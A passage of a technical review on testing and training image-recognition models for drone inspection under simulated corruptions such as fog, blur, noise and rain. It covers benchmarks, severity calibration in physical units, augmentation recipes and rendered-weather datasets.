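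- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 degraded versions of every photograph. Networks should not be trained on any of them before the test, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network performs on disturbances absent from its training data.

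Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares the network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but as a result CE_c doesn't show which corruptions are hardest. ResNet-50, a later and much deeper network, scored 66% for fog and 78% for motion blur. It therefore improved on AlexNet more in fog than in blur, but it didn't necessarily make fewer mistakes in fog.

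On clean photographs, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made about 55% as many mistakes. On degraded images its mCE, which is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100%, was 76.7%, so much of the progress on clean images had not carried over. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's result. By that measure, robustness had declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet. These networks are now old, but later benchmarks use the same design.

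### Aerial images, aircraft and ships

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues extended the method to object detection in 2019. Their benchmarks include COCO-C, built on photographs of everyday objects, and they compare each detector with its own clean score instead of with AlexNet. He, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images*, use the same two measures:

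mPC = average mAP50 over all corruptions and severities

rPC = mPC / mAP50 on clean images

The DOTA-C benchmark applies 19 corruptions at five severities to the 937 test images of DOTA, a collection of aerial images with labelled planes, ships, vehicles and other objects. On the corrupted images, eleven detectors trained on clean images lost 40 to 48% of the mAP50 they scored on the originals.

The relative measure, rPC, can rank the worse detector higher. RoI Transformer scored 0.761 on clean images and 0.399 on degraded ones, an rPC of 52%. Rotated RetinaNet scored 0.684 and 0.373, but its rPC was higher, at 55%, because its clean score was lower. On these figures, RoI Transformer is the better choice for finding objects, since it scored higher in both conditions.

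*Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors for unmanned vessels on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at their original settings. It adds rain, drops on the lens, sun glare, occlusion and six mixtures of corruptions. For one detector from each study, the table shows the share of its mAP50 on clean images that it kept on corrupted ones, averaged over the five severities. The ship figures are for YOLOv8n, a small, fast detector, on photographs taken from the shore.

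| Corruption | Aerial objects (RoI Transformer) | Ships (YOLOv8n) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 83% | 99% |
| Fog | 65% | 95% |
| Motion blur | 56% | 98% |
| Contrast | 56% | 57% |
| Snow | 35% | 59% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 76% |
| Zoom blur | 19% | 62% |

Motion blur barely affected the ship detector but cut the aerial detector's score by almost half. The detectors differ, but object size probably explains much of the difference, because a blur a few pixels long matters less for a ship that fills much of the frame than for a car only a few pixels wide. On a collection of inland-waterway images with many small objects, the same type of ship detector kept 87% of its score under motion blur. A hairline crack is narrower than any of these objects, so a crack detector may well lose more than either column shows.

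Zoom blur is the most damaging degradation for aerial images, but it deserves little weight in inspection. It imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, which an inspection drone rarely does because it mostly flies along a surface. The blur smears each point in proportion to its distance from the centre of the image. He and colleagues degraded the images before cutting them into tiles, so the smear near the edges of a large image could be very long.

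For their second benchmark, DOTA-Cloudy, He and colleagues took real clouds from 30 scenes cut from 10 Landsat 8 satellite images. They isolated the clouds by subtracting a brightness threshold, rescaled what remained to its original average brightness, and laid it over a clean test image. As in the fog model of the previous section, the cloud dims the ground and adds light of its own. The eleven detectors kept 79 to 86% of their clean mAP50, and their results between the clouds hardly changed. Inspection drones fly below the clouds, so this benchmark is more useful for satellite surveys.

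In *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024) built AOT-C for detecting other aircraft from a camera on an aircraft, a different task from drone inspection. They tested eight detectors on seven corruptions at four severities, and average precision fell by a mean of 23 points. YOLOX scored highest on clean images, at 0.693, but dropped to 0.438 on degraded ones. YOLOv5 dropped less, from 0.646 to 0.535 according to the results table or 0.514 according to the text, so choosing by clean score would have meant choosing the weaker of the two for degraded images.

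AOT-C's fog results seem a poor guide to real fog. YOLOv5 scored 0.660 in simulated fog, slightly higher than in clear air, while sensor noise cut its score to 0.325. Arsenos and colleagues designed the corruptions to keep the aircraft visible at every severity, so the test excludes the main effect of fog at long range, which is to hide objects completely.

### Structural damage, roads and power lines

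Tests on inspection images are newer and mostly smaller. Agyemang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-visual modality micro drone-based structural damage detection*, degraded photographs of damaged structures and compared their own detector, DetectorX, with five others. They used three strengths of each disturbance:

| Disturbance | Low | Mild | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur: side of the square averaged | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
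| Noise: standard deviation in grey levels | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Fog: blending strength | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A fourth disturbance altered the lighting. On clean images DetectorX had a recall of 0.84. At the high setting, recall fell to 0.71 under blur, 0.70 under noise and 0.68 under altered lighting, so the share of damage it missed rose from 16% to around 30%. The paper's conclusion labels these figures "extreme", but the noise and lighting figures match those in its results section for the high setting. In a separate test with much stronger blur, noise and fog, precision and recall fell to between 0.38 and 0.44, and fog did the most harm. Heavy fog also shrank the predicted boxes, which lowers their IoU with the true ones.

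Agyemang and colleagues present DetectorX as a more robust design. Its recall was two points higher than that of YOLOX-m, the best rival, on clean images and one or two points higher at the high setting, so its lead did not grow under degradation. The results are better evidence that the disturbances hurt damage detectors in general than that this design resists them.

*Coarse-to-fine crack cue for robust crack detection* (2025) tested crack networks under low contrast and defocus blur. One of the methods it compared, LIOT, describes an image by the brightness order of neighbouring pixels. Lowering the contrast preserves that order, because a crack darker than the concrete remains darker. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels and can change their order, and LIOT did poorly on blurred images. Good results on a low-contrast test therefore don't show that a crack detector will handle blur. The paper's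 own method, which gives the network an extra cue about where cracks are likely to lie, reduced the drop in performance in most cases.

*RMR-P* (2026) degrades road-surface images of potholes and cracks with motion blur, defocus and low light. It also combines motion blur with low light and noise, a more realistic test that resembles conditions at dusk. The software records the direction and length of each blur, with length expressed as a fraction of 25 pixels, so a user can convert a setting into a flight speed. *RMR-P* divides the clean images into training and test sets before degrading them, which prevents a blurred copy of a test image from ending up in the training set and making the model look more robust than it is.

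Power lines are hard to segment because they are thin and cover only a small part of an image. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) adds fog, rain, snow, sun flare and shadow at three severities to TTPLA, a public set of about 1,100 aerial images of power lines. It uses the degraded images to study a language model that judges whether a segmentation looks right, and measures how consistent the judge's verdicts are over five runs. This consistency doesn't measure how many lines the segmentation model misses in fog, though the same images could be used to test that.

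### Crops and leaves

Brightness changes were among the mildest corruptions for aerial objects and ships, but they were the worst for a crop disease classifier. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested a small network that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs. Its accuracy was 99.57% on clean images. Brightening the images reduced this to 90.21% at severity level 1 and 23.85% at level 5, and darkening them reduced it to 23.21%. Blur and JPEG compression did the least harm of the five corruptions. A disease may show mainly as a change in colour or shade, which would make a leaf classifier more sensitive to exposure than a ship detector. The two studies also set their own brightness levels, so harsher settings may explain some of the difference.

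Another leaf classifier was more sensitive to blur. In *AgriSense* (2026), EfficientNet-B0, a common compact network, had an accuracy of 36.91% on 9,828 test images after a Gaussian blur with a radius of only 2 pixels. The researchers reran the first 64 clean images and got exactly the same predictions, which makes an error in the basic test code less likely. They warn that this check neither verifies every corruption nor explains the sensitivity to blur. A team that gets such a result should look at the degraded images before blaming the network, because a mistake in the code that adds the blur would produce the same low score.

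The performance of field segmentation from drone images can drop abruptly as blur increases. The simulation by Kiran and colleagues, described in the previous section, blurs images according to a drone's movement and rotation. Besides their own networks, they tested SegFormer-B1, which uses a transformer design instead of the more traditional convolutional one. Its mIoU was 0.406 on sharp images, 0.351 at the second severity (a loss of 13%) and 0.139 at the fourth (a loss of 66%). The convolutional network lost 68% at the fourth severity, so changing to a transformer gave almost no protection there. An average over the severities would not have shown that SegFormer performed fairly well under moderate blur.

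### Two disturbances at once

Most of these tests add disturbances one at a time, although low light, noise and blur usually occur together. Wang and colleagues' results on mixtures show why it matters to test combinations. If two disturbances acted independently, the fraction of the clean-image score retained under both would be roughly the product of the fractions retained under each alone. The table compares that product with the measured fraction for YOLOv8n on the ship images.

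| Mixture | First alone | Second alone | Product | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops on the lens + low contrast | 98% | 57% | 56% | 41% |
| Frost + fog | 54% | 95% | 51% | 42% |
| Rain + fog | 78% | 95% | 74% | 75% |
| Sun glare + motion blur | 96% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Gaussian noise + low contrast | 76% | 57% | 43% | 52% |

Multiplying the figures gives only a rough guide, because each is an average over five severities. Even so, drops on the lens were nearly harmless alone but removed another 16 points of the clean score when contrast was already low, so a team that tested drops only on their own would have missed the problem.

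Noise and low contrast together did less harm than the product of their separate effects predicts. The order of the two steps may explain this. If software adds noise before lowering the contrast, it weakens the noise too. In a real camera, fog or dim light lowers the contrast before the sensor adds noise, so the noise keeps its full strength. Software that simulates a dusk flight should therefore change the light first, then blur the image, add sensor noise and compress the file.

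### Matching blur severity to a flight

Level 3 fog and level 3 blur are not equivalent in severity. Wang and colleagues say their levels were set subjectively, as are those in most benchmarks. Two models can still be compared fairly on the same degraded images, but comparing two disturbances is fair only if their settings are about equally likely in use, and judging that requires settings in physical units.

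For motion blur, the blur-length formula of the previous section supplies them. Solved for speed, it becomes

speed = blur length × ground sampling distance / exposure time

The table gives the forward speed that would produce three blur lengths with four camera set-ups.

| Blur length | 0.5 mm per pixel, 1/1000 s | 1 mm per pixel, 1/1000 s | 1 mm per pixel, 1/250 s | 10 mm per pixel, 1/1000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
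| 5 pixels | 2.5 m/s | 5 m/s | 1.3 m/s | 50 m/s |
| 15 pixels | 7.5 m/s | 15 m/s | 3.8 m/s | 150 m/s |
| 25 pixels | 12.5 m/s | 25 m/s | 6.3 m/s | 250 m/s |

A 15-pixel blur is possible in a close bridge survey under heavy cloud, where the exposure time may be 1/250 s. In a crop survey at 10 mm per pixel and 1/1000 s, no inspection drone flies fast enough to cause that much blur, so it would have to come from rotation. Wind can also move the crop. *Motion Blur Robust Wheat Pest Damage Detection with Dynamic Fuzzy Feature Fusion* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 15 pixels for the resulting leaf blur, apparently based on earlier work. This range is a useful starting point, but applying it to another camera requires the exposure time and the ground sampling distance.

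The blur length must also match the model's input size. Suppose a camera takes frames 8,000 pixels wide and the software shrinks them to 1,280 before detection. A 5-pixel blur in the original is then only 0.8 pixels long. A 5-pixel blur added after shrinking corresponds to about 31 pixels in the original. If each original pixel covers 1 mm and the camera moves at 5 m/s, that much blur would take an exposure of about 1/160 s. It is safest to blur the full-size image and then shrink it the way the working system does.

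An operator can choose blur severities using data from past flights. Flight logs record speed and rotation, and image files usually record exposure time, so software can estimate the blur length in each frame. The median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile of those lengths are sensible severities to test, representing an ordinary frame, a poor one and one of the worst. The source images need to be sharp because any blur they already contain adds to the artificial blur.

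The direction of motion blur matters as much as its length. Agyemang and colleagues averaged pixels over a square, which fades cracks at every angle, not only those that cross the flight path. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a study of segmentation in aerial images, averages along a line, which imitates steady motion well, but the line is always horizontal and the same length. A test for cracks should rotate the blur to match the headings in the flight plan.

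### Fog and noise in physical units

Fog settings convert to visibility in a similar way. If a blending strength of b means that the fog supplies a share b of each pixel's value, the transmission is 1 − b. With the 2% definition of visibility from the previous section, the visibility V for an asset at distance d is

V = 3.912 × d / −ln(1 − b)

For a photograph taken from 5 m, Agyemang and colleagues' fog strengths of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 would correspond to visibilities of about 55, 21 and 8 m. Few crews would fly in any of these. From 30 m, the same strengths correspond to about 330, 130 and 50 m, and flying in the first is at least conceivable. A visibility of 500 m corresponds to a strength of only 0.04 at 5 m. The large losses in heavy artificial fog therefore have little bearing on close-ups taken in fog thin enough to fly in.

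Noise can be matched to light levels, though less exactly, because ordinary image files do not store brightness in exact proportion to light. The high noise setting, a standard deviation of 12 grey levels, gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11 on a mid-grey pixel of 128. The example camera in the previous section had ratios of 25 at 5,000 lux and 7.8 at 500 lux, so this setting resembles a dim day rather than night. The separate extreme test used a standard deviation of 50, which gives a ratio of 2.6, close to the camera's ratio at 50 lux.

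### What the added effects leave out

Calibration cannot make an artificial disturbance realistic if its effect varies across the image in the wrong way. *ROSE-SAM3* makes fog by blending every pixel with the same light grey, whatever its distance. That is nearly right for a wall photographed head-on or a flat field from above, because all the pixels are about equally far away. It is wrong for an insulator with a hillside behind it, because real fog would obscure the hillside more and might even make the insulator easier to find. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloudy pattern, so it doesn't depend on distance either.

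Artificial rain has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues draw between 2,000 and 4,500 thin streaks, whose brightness depends on the severity setting, not the light in the scene, so a streak that looks natural at noon may be far too bright at dusk. The software also leaves surfaces dry, although the look of wet concrete may matter more to an inspector than the streaks. Wang and colleagues' artificial sun glare always starts at the top edge of the object to be found, whereas real glare appears wherever the sun, surface and camera line up. This placement tests a difficult case but does not show how often that case would occur.

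Corruption tests also keep the original labels, however strong the disturbance. *ROSE-SAM3*, for instance, uses the same label mask for the clean and degraded images. If the model doesn't find a crack that blur has erased, that still counts as a miss. This is the right count for an operator, who needs to know how many cracks go unfound, but it mixes erased cracks with ones the model could still learn to recognise. Repeating the first section's check with an inspector at each severity shows where people also begin to miss cracks.

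## Training on altered copies of clear images

The software that degrades test images can also produce training images. Augmentation means adding altered copies of training images so that a model learns from more varied inputs. Its main appeal is that nobody has to fly in bad weather. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), which presents a collection of drone images of urban scenes, reports that flying in dense fog or heavy rain was impractical because visibility was poor and the drone unstable. Its fog, rain and night scenes were made by altering clear images, with the labels kept aligned.

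### The procedure

An augmentation routine typically runs each time the training software loads an image:

1. Choose a disturbance. Each one has a set probability, so some images get none and others get several.
2. Draw its severity from a range.
3. Alter the image in the order a camera would: light first, then fog, blur and sensor noise.
4. Keep the label, or correct it if the defect has moved or disappeared.
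5. Mix altered and clean images in a set proportion.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection*, give a recipe for a network that sorts images of bridge decks into cracked and sound. It includes these five disturbances:

| Disturbance | Probability | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven light or low contrast | 0.5 | Backlight and shade |
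| Motion blur, 3–7 pixels | 0.3 | Vibration in flight |
| Random shadows | 0.25 | Shadows of the bridge itself |
| Mild defocus, 3–5 pixels | 0.2 | Autofocus errors |
| Fog or dust | 0.2 | Hazy or dusty air |

If the software decides independently whether to apply each of the five disturbances, about 17% of images stay unaltered and 15% get both poor light and motion blur, as a flight at dusk would produce. If it chooses again on every pass through the data, a network trained for 100 passes receives about 30 blurred versions of each photograph. Saving the altered copies in advance takes less computing during training but repeats the same severities.

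Neither method adds images of new assets. Faisal and colleagues describe an insulator detector whose developers turned 3,500 images into 56,000, or 16 for every original. The larger set still shows the same insulators against the same backgrounds.

Choosing the severity range takes as much thought as choosing the disturbance. Suppose a team wants fog with visibilities from 100 to 1,000 m for an asset 20 m away. If the software draws the visibility evenly, half the foggy images have a transmission above 0.87. If it draws the fog density β evenly between the same two limits, the median density gives a visibility of about 180 m and a transmission of 0.65, so the typical training image is much foggier. For blur, the software can draw lengths from past flight logs.

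### Brightness, colour and shadows

With pixel values v scaled from 0 to 1, the two usual changes of brightness are

v′ = a × v + b,  v′ = v^γ

A linear change multiplies each pixel value by a, adds b, and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, everything above 0.67 becomes pure white, as in an overexposed photograph. A gamma change raises each value to the power γ, which changes the tones between black and white but not black or white themselves. A γ of 2 darkens mid-grey from 0.50 to 0.25, and a γ of 0.5 lightens it to 0.71. *Unit* (2025), a dataset for detecting building units, adjusts brightness in another colour space and then converts the image back.

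Darkening a noon photograph to imitate dusk reduces the noise along with the signal, so the copy is cleaner than any real dusk image unless the software adds noise afterwards. According to *FlyAwareV2*, formulas cannot reproduce night or rain scenes, because the appearance of these scenes depends on lamps, reflections and the materials in each image.

Multiplying the red, green and blue channels by different amounts imitates a change in the colour of the light, such as the bluer light in shade. The range of multipliers has to stay narrow when the model relies on colour to tell classes apart. If the software turns a healthy leaf yellow and keeps the label "healthy", it trains a disease classifier to treat yellowing as healthy.

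To make a shadow, the software draws a shape, darkens the pixels inside it and softens the edge. In the earlier example, where the sun supplied 80 units of light and the sky 20, a shadow leaves 20% of the light. Ordinary image files store brightness on a curve, usually with a gamma of about 2.2, so the software should multiply the stored values by about 0.48 instead of 0.2. It should also shade cracked and uncracked surfaces equally often. Otherwise the network may learn to use shadows to predict the label.

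### Fog from a depth map and blur from a flight

Artificial fog uses the scattering formula from the section on image changes, which requires a distance for every pixel. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) estimate these distances from a single photograph with a network called MiDaS. They rescale its output from 0 (nearest) to 1 (farthest), compute the transmission, and smooth it along the edges of objects. They take the fog's colour from the brightest pixels in the image.

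MiDaS estimates relative depth, not distance in metres, so β only sets the strength of the fog. Pouladi and colleagues use β values of 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6, which leave the farthest pixels with 67%, 45%, 20%, 9% and 3% of their light. They warn against comparing β values between studies, because a well-known set of foggy street scenes uses distances in metres and β values of at most 0.02.

They also take the limits for rescaling from a whole set of images instead of from each image. If the software rescaled each inspection image separately, the far edge of a wall 5 m away would get as much fog as a hillside. A drone with a laser scanner can avoid the problem by measuring distances in metres.

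For motion blur, the software picks a random length and direction and builds a kernel, a small grid of weights that add up to one and lie along a line. It replaces each pixel with the weighted average of its neighbours. Equal weights imitate constant speed, and unequal weights imitate acceleration. *Unit* varies the kernel's size and weights. At an exposure of 1/1000 s, the 3 to 7 pixels in Li and colleagues' recipe correspond to forward flight at 3 to 7 m/s if each pixel covers 1 mm, and at 0.6 to 1.4 m/s if each covers 0.2 mm.

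### When the label should change

If an alteration moves pixels, any box or mask has to move with them. Perspective distortion, which Li and colleagues also use, requires this, but it doesn't change whether an image is labelled "cracked" or "sound". A blur kernel that extends in only one direction shifts the defect by half the blur length, so the kernel should be symmetrical.

Fog and blur can also erase a defect and leave its label behind. A rough measure of what remains is

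detectability = remaining contrast × √(number of pixels the defect covers) / noise

A crack one pixel wide and 30 pixels long, 20 grey levels darker than the concrete, has a detectability of 13.7 in an image whose noise has a standard deviation of 8 levels. A 5-pixel blur across the crack spreads it over 150 pixels with a contrast of 4 levels, which lowers its detectability to 6.1. A 25-pixel blur lowers it to 2.7. Below about 3, chance patterns in the noise start to look like cracks. The texture of real concrete adds to the confusion, so a team should check the limit by showing some altered images to an inspector.

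How to handle images below the limit depends on the task. For a classifier, the team can often keep the original label. If one image in seven shows a crack and the software blurs cracked and sound images equally, the network learns to give a featureless patch a crack probability of about 14%, which is reasonable. For a detector, a box around an invisible defect rewards guessing, which leads to false positives. The training software can leave that area out of the error calculation, or the team can add a label such as "cannot judge" so the crew knows to fly the wall again. Changing the label to "sound" is the worst choice because it teaches the model to pass unreadable images.

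These corrections apply only to training. In the test set, an erased crack still counts as a miss.

### When training and test share a generator

Software that generates artificial weather leaves regularities that real weather lacks, such as a fixed shade of grey or streaks of equal width. A network trained on these images can learn to cope with those regularities. If the test images come from the same generator, this can raise the score along with any real tolerance of fog or rain, so the score probably overstates the benefit in the field. Comparing this network with one trained only on clear images still has some value, because it shows that the altered images contain evidence that the second network failed to use. A stricter test would use a different generator, one not used in training.

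### Fog at ten levels

The most detailed experiment on severity concerns drone detection from the ground, not inspection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* used 318 colour video sequences with 280,067 labelled drones, and tested on sequences from separate videos. The researchers trained two versions of the detector YOLOv5m from the same starting point with the same settings, one on clear images only and the other on an equal mix of clear and foggy images, with all ten fog levels equally common. They trained each version three times and averaged the results.

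| Fog density β | Recall, clear-only training | Recall, fog-aware training | mAP50–95, clear-only training | mAP50–95, fog-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| 0.05 | 0.745 | 0.862 | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| 0.07 | 0.382 | 0.816 | 0.188 | 0.463 |
| 0.09 | 0.187 | 0.760 | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| 0.11 | 0.042 | 0.653 | 0.047 | 0.314 |
| 0.14 | 0.010 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.093 |

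Fog-aware training raised mAP50–95 by at most 0.320, at β = 0.09. The three training runs differed from one another by far less than that. Accuracy still collapsed with fog-aware training, but in denser fog.

The researchers conclude that most of the loss occurs in light to moderate fog, but their lightest fog is thick for most of the drones. Instead of a depth map, they use a distance that is greatest at the centre of the frame and shrinks towards the corners. If the software adds the fog to full frames of 1920 by 1080 pixels, as the description suggests, the centre keeps 11% of its light at the lightest level and 0.2% at the thickest. This corresponds to visibilities of about 540 m and 190 m for a drone 300 m away, but about 9 m and 3 m for an insulator 5 m away, and no crew would fly in fog that thick. The results therefore apply much more to long-range viewing than to close-ups.

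The operators kept the drones near the centre of the frame, where the artificial fog is thickest. At the heaviest fog level, a drone 100 grey levels darker than the sky would end up only 0.2 levels darker, and rounding to whole grey levels would erase the difference. The training set still had a box marking the drone. Training therefore probably could not have prevented some of the misses at the last few fog levels, and the empty boxes may have taught the model to guess.

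The fog mainly reduced the number of detections and their confidence. From about β = 0.09, the clear-only model made almost no correct detections with high confidence, while many of the fog-aware model's correct detections kept a confidence near 0.8 at every fog level. The mean IoU of the remaining boxes stayed at about 0.75 for both models, but that average excludes boxes with an IoU below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.25. For the clear-only model, mAP50–95 fell from 59% of mAP50 in clear air to 37% at β = 0.07, which suggests that its less confident boxes fit the objects less closely in fog.

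### Object size and the colour of the fog

The researchers expected fog to harm detection of small drones most, but report that their results do not support this. They compared clear air with the thickest fog, where the clear-only model had lost at least 96% of its mAP50–95 in every size group, so the results in lighter fog are more informative. At β = 0.05, the same model lost 52% on drones under 50 pixels, 36% on medium ones and 24% on those of 90 pixels or more. At β = 0.09, the fog-aware model lost 33%, 28% and 10%, respectively. These figures come from a single training run, but they fit the researchers' original expectation. This is a concern for inspection, where many defects are only a few pixels wide.

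The clear-only model was trained on images 640 pixels wide. Running it on images 1,280 pixels wide lowered its recall on small drones from 0.947 to 0.917 in clear air and from 0.624 to 0.517 at β = 0.07. The team did not retrain the model at the larger size, so training at full resolution might still help.

The researchers also varied the atmospheric light, which is the brightness of the fog itself. Training used a value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tests added 0.3 and 0.7. Both models did worse in brighter fog, but the fog-aware model was less affected and did better than the other at every setting. This is modest evidence that what it learned carries over to fog of different brightness from the fog in its training images.

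They made a second change to the generator, spreading the fog evenly over the frame, but tested only the clear-only model on the resulting images. Its score fell along a similar curve, from 0.492 in the lightest fog to 0.114 in the thickest. Testing the fog-aware model on the same images would have shown whether its gain depends on the pattern of fog it trained on.

### How much fog to mix in

Pouladi and colleagues, also working on drone detection, replaced 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% of the clear training images with foggy versions, each at one of the five strengths chosen at random. For all three detector sizes, adding any foggy images helped more than changing their proportion. Without fog in training, recall fell much more than precision as the fog thickened, so the detectors' errors were mostly missed drones rather than false detections.

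They then ran the detectors on videos from another collection and measured tracking accuracy. Tracking accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of errors (misses, false positives and identity mix-ups) to true objects, so it is negative when errors outnumber true objects. The table gives their results with the tracking program ByteTrack, averaged over four videos and three detector sizes.

| Video | No fog in training | 50% fog | 100% fog |
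|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Fog strength 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Fog strength 3.6 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The benefit of training on foggy images carried over to new scenes, although the fog came from the same generator as in training. Making half the training images foggy worked about as well as making all of them foggy. Four videos are too few to choose between the two, and results in the thickest fog varied by detector. The largest detector did worse in every video when all its training images were foggy than when half were, while the two smaller ones did better.

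General-purpose augmentation can also affect performance in fog. *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* (2026) compared several methods on a set of foggy drone images. MixUp, which blends two photographs into one, gave an mAP of 52.7%. Copy-Paste, which cuts objects out and pastes them into other scenes, gave 44.5%, although its precision was slightly higher. The researchers attribute the lower mAP to the model's reliance on the sharp edges of pasted objects, which fog removes. MixUp may have done better because it is close to the fog formula, with a second photograph in place of the grey veil.

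### Rain, noise and blur

An older drone-detection study, from King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals in Saudi Arabia, tested the same remedy on other disturbances. Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection*, trained five detectors on 9,725 clean images. They then retrained them on those images plus about as many altered copies, split almost equally between rain, noise and motion blur. Their best model overall was YOLOv5m, with these mAP50 scores:

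| Test images | Clean training | Retrained | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.6 | 94.6 | – |
| Torrential rain | 47.9 | 83.3 | 74% |
| High noise | 45.5 | 84.8 | 78% |
| High motion blur | 21.9 | 66.8 | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives the losses before retraining as 50.62 points in rain, 52.40 in noise and 77.0 in blur. The losses calculated from the scores in its results are 47.7, 50.1 and 73.7 points, so the abstract's figures are roughly percentages of the clean score. The gains from retraining, 35.4, 39.3 and 44.9, are correctly given in points.

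Munir and colleagues used the same methods to create the training and test disturbances: blur filters of three sizes, noise of three strengths and three kinds of artificial rain. The recovery therefore shows that the detector can learn these effects, but it doesn't show how well the detector would work in a real storm. Retraining also doubled the number of images in each pass, so the retrained model received more training. That probably explains little of the gain, because the model's score on clean images did not rise.

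The benefit also depended on the detector. In torrential rain, retraining raised the score of YOLO-NAS, a detector designed partly by automated search, only from 50.9 to 68.9, although it had scored higher than YOLOv5m before retraining.

### Insulators, cracks and crops

Evidence from inspection itself is more limited. In 2022, a separate team published the Synthetic Foggy Insulator Dataset, which contains 13,000 images with artificial fog. Faisal and colleagues report in their review that the team also built a detector for it, a version of YOLOv5 that learns which of its internal features to emphasise. The detector reached an mAP50–95 of 0.883. Faisal and colleagues warn that artificial fog may miss much of the variety of real fog and that the team tested the detector mainly on its own dataset. The score also measures how well the detector finds insulators, not faults on them, and does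 not by itself show how much the fog training helped.

Li and colleagues report that their bridge-crack system raised recall by 3.95% and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 2.51% over a baseline network. These gains are for the whole system, which combines augmentation with an attention module that helps the network focus on cracks and a training rule that gives more weight to errors on cracked images. That rule could raise recall without any artificial blur or fog. Both figures are also averages over the bridge-deck images, so they do not show recall in shadow or under blur.

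The crop segmentation results of Kiran and colleagues, described earlier, isolate the effect of blur better because they compare the same type of network trained with and without blurred images. The test blur was also simulated, so the results are evidence that a crop model can learn from blurred images, but not that it would improve as much on images blurred by real wind.

### The cost in clear air

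Training on degraded images can make a model slightly worse on good ones. In the ten-level fog experiment, mAP50–95 in clear air fell by 9.1%, from 0.567 to 0.515. The researchers attribute the drop to extra false detections, but in their averages recall fell by 2.3 points and precision by 2.5, so missed drones mattered about as much. The drop was largest for small drones, at 15%, compared with 7 to 8% for the groups of larger drones. Inspection teams should therefore check clear-air recall separately for their smallest defects.

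All five of Munir and colleagues' detectors also lost 0.7 to 5.6 points of accuracy on clean images, even though every clean image stayed in the training set. In contrast, Pouladi and colleagues' tracking scores on clear video improved after fog training. Their videos came from a different collection, and the extra variety may have helped the detectors cope with unfamiliar scenes as well as fog.

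Whether a cost is worth paying depends on how often the bad conditions occur. If augmentation lowers recall by c in clear air and raises it by g in fog, it finds more objects overall when the share of objects seen in fog is greater than

c / (c + g)

In the ten-level experiment, c is 0.023. At the lightest fog level, g is 0.117, so the fog-aware model does better overall once more than 16% of the drones appear in such fog. At β = 0.07, g is 0.434 and the threshold falls to 5%. Pouladi and colleagues suggest keeping both models and switching between them according to visibility. An operator could then avoid choosing one model, but a wrong visibility estimate would send images to the wrong one.

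## Training and testing on rendered weather

Adding fog or rain to a finished photograph doesn't change the sunlight in it. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) point out that Munir and colleagues' drone-detection images still show direct sun and cast shadows beneath the artificial rain. A 3D engine, the software that draws video games, avoids this by computing the whole picture from a model of the scene. The user can dim the sun, strip the trees of leaves or thicken the fog, and the engine redraws the same view.

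### How an engine renders weather

A scene file describes surfaces, lights and a virtual camera. For each frame, the rendering engine calculates how much light reaches every surface and how much of that light then reaches the camera. It has the exact distance to each surface, so it can add fog without estimating depth from a photograph.

Lenhard and colleagues used Colosseum, a drone simulator that runs on Unreal Engine 5. It has separate intensity settings from 0 to 1 for rain, fog, snow and falling leaves. Other controls set the position and strength of the sun, the colour of the light and the density of the clouds. The team changed the season by recolouring the leaves or replacing the trees with bare or snowy ones.

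The engine can also supply the labels, because it records which object produced each pixel. *SimD3* (Pandat, Muvva and colleagues, 2026) uses it to produce a second image that marks every pixel with its class, then draws a tight box around each connected region. This needs no manual labelling, but a wire crossing in front of an object could split its region in two and produce two boxes. As with fog added to photographs, a drone that the weather hides completely keeps its label.

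### What paired frames isolate

Lenhard and colleagues started from SynDroneVision, their earlier collection of 140,038 rendered images for detecting drones from the ground, not for inspection. They chose 15 of its 72 sequences, all in urban settings, and re-rendered about 200 frames from each in every combination of season, weather and severity. The camera and drone positions are unchanged, so each new frame has a matching clear-weather frame. The new dataset, SynDroneVision-Weather, has 55,187 images.

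| Condition | Images | Intensity settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 15,997 | light 0.2–0.4, heavy 0.8–1.0 |
| Fog | 14,797 | light 0.2–0.4, heavy 0.8–1.0 |
| Rain with fog | 7,596 | rain 0.8, fog 0.2 |
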